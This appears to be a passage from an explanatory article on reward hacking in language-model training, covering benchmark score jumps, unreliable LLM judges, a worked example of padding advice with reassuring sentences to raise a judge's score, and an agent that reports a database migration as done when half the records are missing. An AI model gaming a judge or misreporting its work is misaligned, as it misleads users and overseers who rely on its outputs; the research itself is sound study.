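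The problem set had changed in between. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7. The corrections can't account for most of the rise, because 31 problems stayed the same and a score of 97.6% allows only one wrong answer. Epoch adds that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

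Astra also solved the only Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved before. Jay Pantone, who wrote the problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own. The checker could not detect this difference because it tests only the answer.

Near-perfect scores on these problems haven't carried over to unsolved ones. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom collected 68 open problems and asked models for proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. With a budget of $300 per problem, Astra solved two (3%). The open problems may simply be harder, but models also can't have memorised the answers, because nobody had found them.

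### Rewards from a judge

No program can check whether a letter of condolence is good. Developers may instead train a *reward model* to predict which of two texts people will prefer, or ask a language model to judge each text against a list of criteria, called a *rubric*.

These judges can be very unreliable. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested them on pairs of creative texts. Language models agreed with human preferences 53.9% of the time on average and reward models 58.2%, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

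*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Bias does harm when it favours some answers over others. A bias that adds the same amount to every answer is harmless in GRPO, because subtracting the group's average removes it.

In an invented example, a model that gives advice can add reassuring sentences. The first one or two help the reader and any more get in the way, but the judge gives an extra point for every one.

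| Reassuring sentences | True quality | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 6.75 | 7.75 |
| 2 | 7 | 9 |
| 3 | 6.75 | 9.75 |
| 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 5 | 4.75 | 9.75 |

At first, training improves both the judge's score and the quality of the advice. Once the policy adds more than two sentences, the score keeps rising but the quality falls. The perfect policy for this judge adds four sentences, and its advice is no better than it was before training.

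*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this effect with learned reward models. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, also found it with rubrics. They trained models on medical questions with a cheap language model as the judge. Every 20 steps, they gave each model questions from a different medical test and had both the cheap judge and a stronger one mark the answers.

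For a model with 8 billion parameters, the scores from both judges rose at first. The score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score rose to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 percentage points from its peak. The stronger judge also makes mistakes, but if it were only stricter by a fixed amount, its score would have kept rising with the weaker judge's.

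Training can produce quite specific faults. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes judges that give high marks for empty assurances and generic safety advice even when the required content is missing. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports that creative-writing training needed a penalty by step 10 for dialogue that sounds dramatic but contradicts itself, and another by step 15 for garbled fragments of text.

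A better judge doesn't solve the problem if the rubric is incomplete. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used strong judges to compare a trained model with its base model. The judges preferred the trained model when they followed the rubric, but preferred the base model when they judged overall quality without it. The rubric rewarded complete coverage more directly than it penalised wordiness, factual errors and irrelevant material.

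Long projects are even harder, because the judge may see only an account of the work. An agent might report that it has moved a company's records to a new database when half of them are missing. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) measures how often judges pass such failed work, and warns that a judge with no access to real outcomes can reward fluent writing. It develops its rubrics from examples with known outcomes.

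### Is the agent at fault, or the reward?

A poor answer may come from a model that can't do better or from a reward that favours the wrong thing. Researchers can tell these apart by changing either the model or the reward and keeping the other fixed. Yang and colleagues trained models of three sizes with the same medical rubrics and judge. The table gives average scores late in training. The middle column is the stronger judge's score plus the reported gap between the two judges.

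| Parameters | Cheap judge, training topics | Cheap judge, separate medical test | Stronger judge, same test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 97.2% | 66.3% | 16.3% |
| 4 billion | 96.9% | 70.1% | 23.2% |
| 8 billion | 98.0% | 68.5% | 28.2% |

The last column shows a limit of the agent, since larger models gave better answers under the same reward. In the first column the limit is in the reward, since all three models score close to the maximum. The training reward therefore barely distinguishes between them, and a perfect score would add almost nothing.

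Yang and colleagues also kept the model and changed the reward. At each step they ignored a random 30–50% of the criteria, so that the model couldn't rely on satisfying the same ones. On science questions, this raised the largest model's score late in training from 50.4% to as much as 57.4%. Its answers still got worse after the peak, but more slowly.

The amount of human feedback also limits what a reward can achieve. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used each one to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses. The greatest true improvement grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By that formula, matching the gain from 600 to 300,000 comparisons a second time would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. A plain logarithm fits the data almost as well and gives 150 million.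 Generating more responses wouldn't help, because once true improvement has peaked, a longer search finds more of the reward model's mistakes.

When the reward is flawed, a more capable agent can do worse because it gets closer to the wrong optimum. More training can have the same effect, so the argument that a limited agent should never stop learning doesn't apply here. Yang and colleagues' largest medical model scored higher with the stronger judge at step 240 than at step 600. Its developers could have stopped at step 240, but the training reward was still rising, and only the stronger judge, which costs 20 times as much to run, showed that the answers were getting worse.
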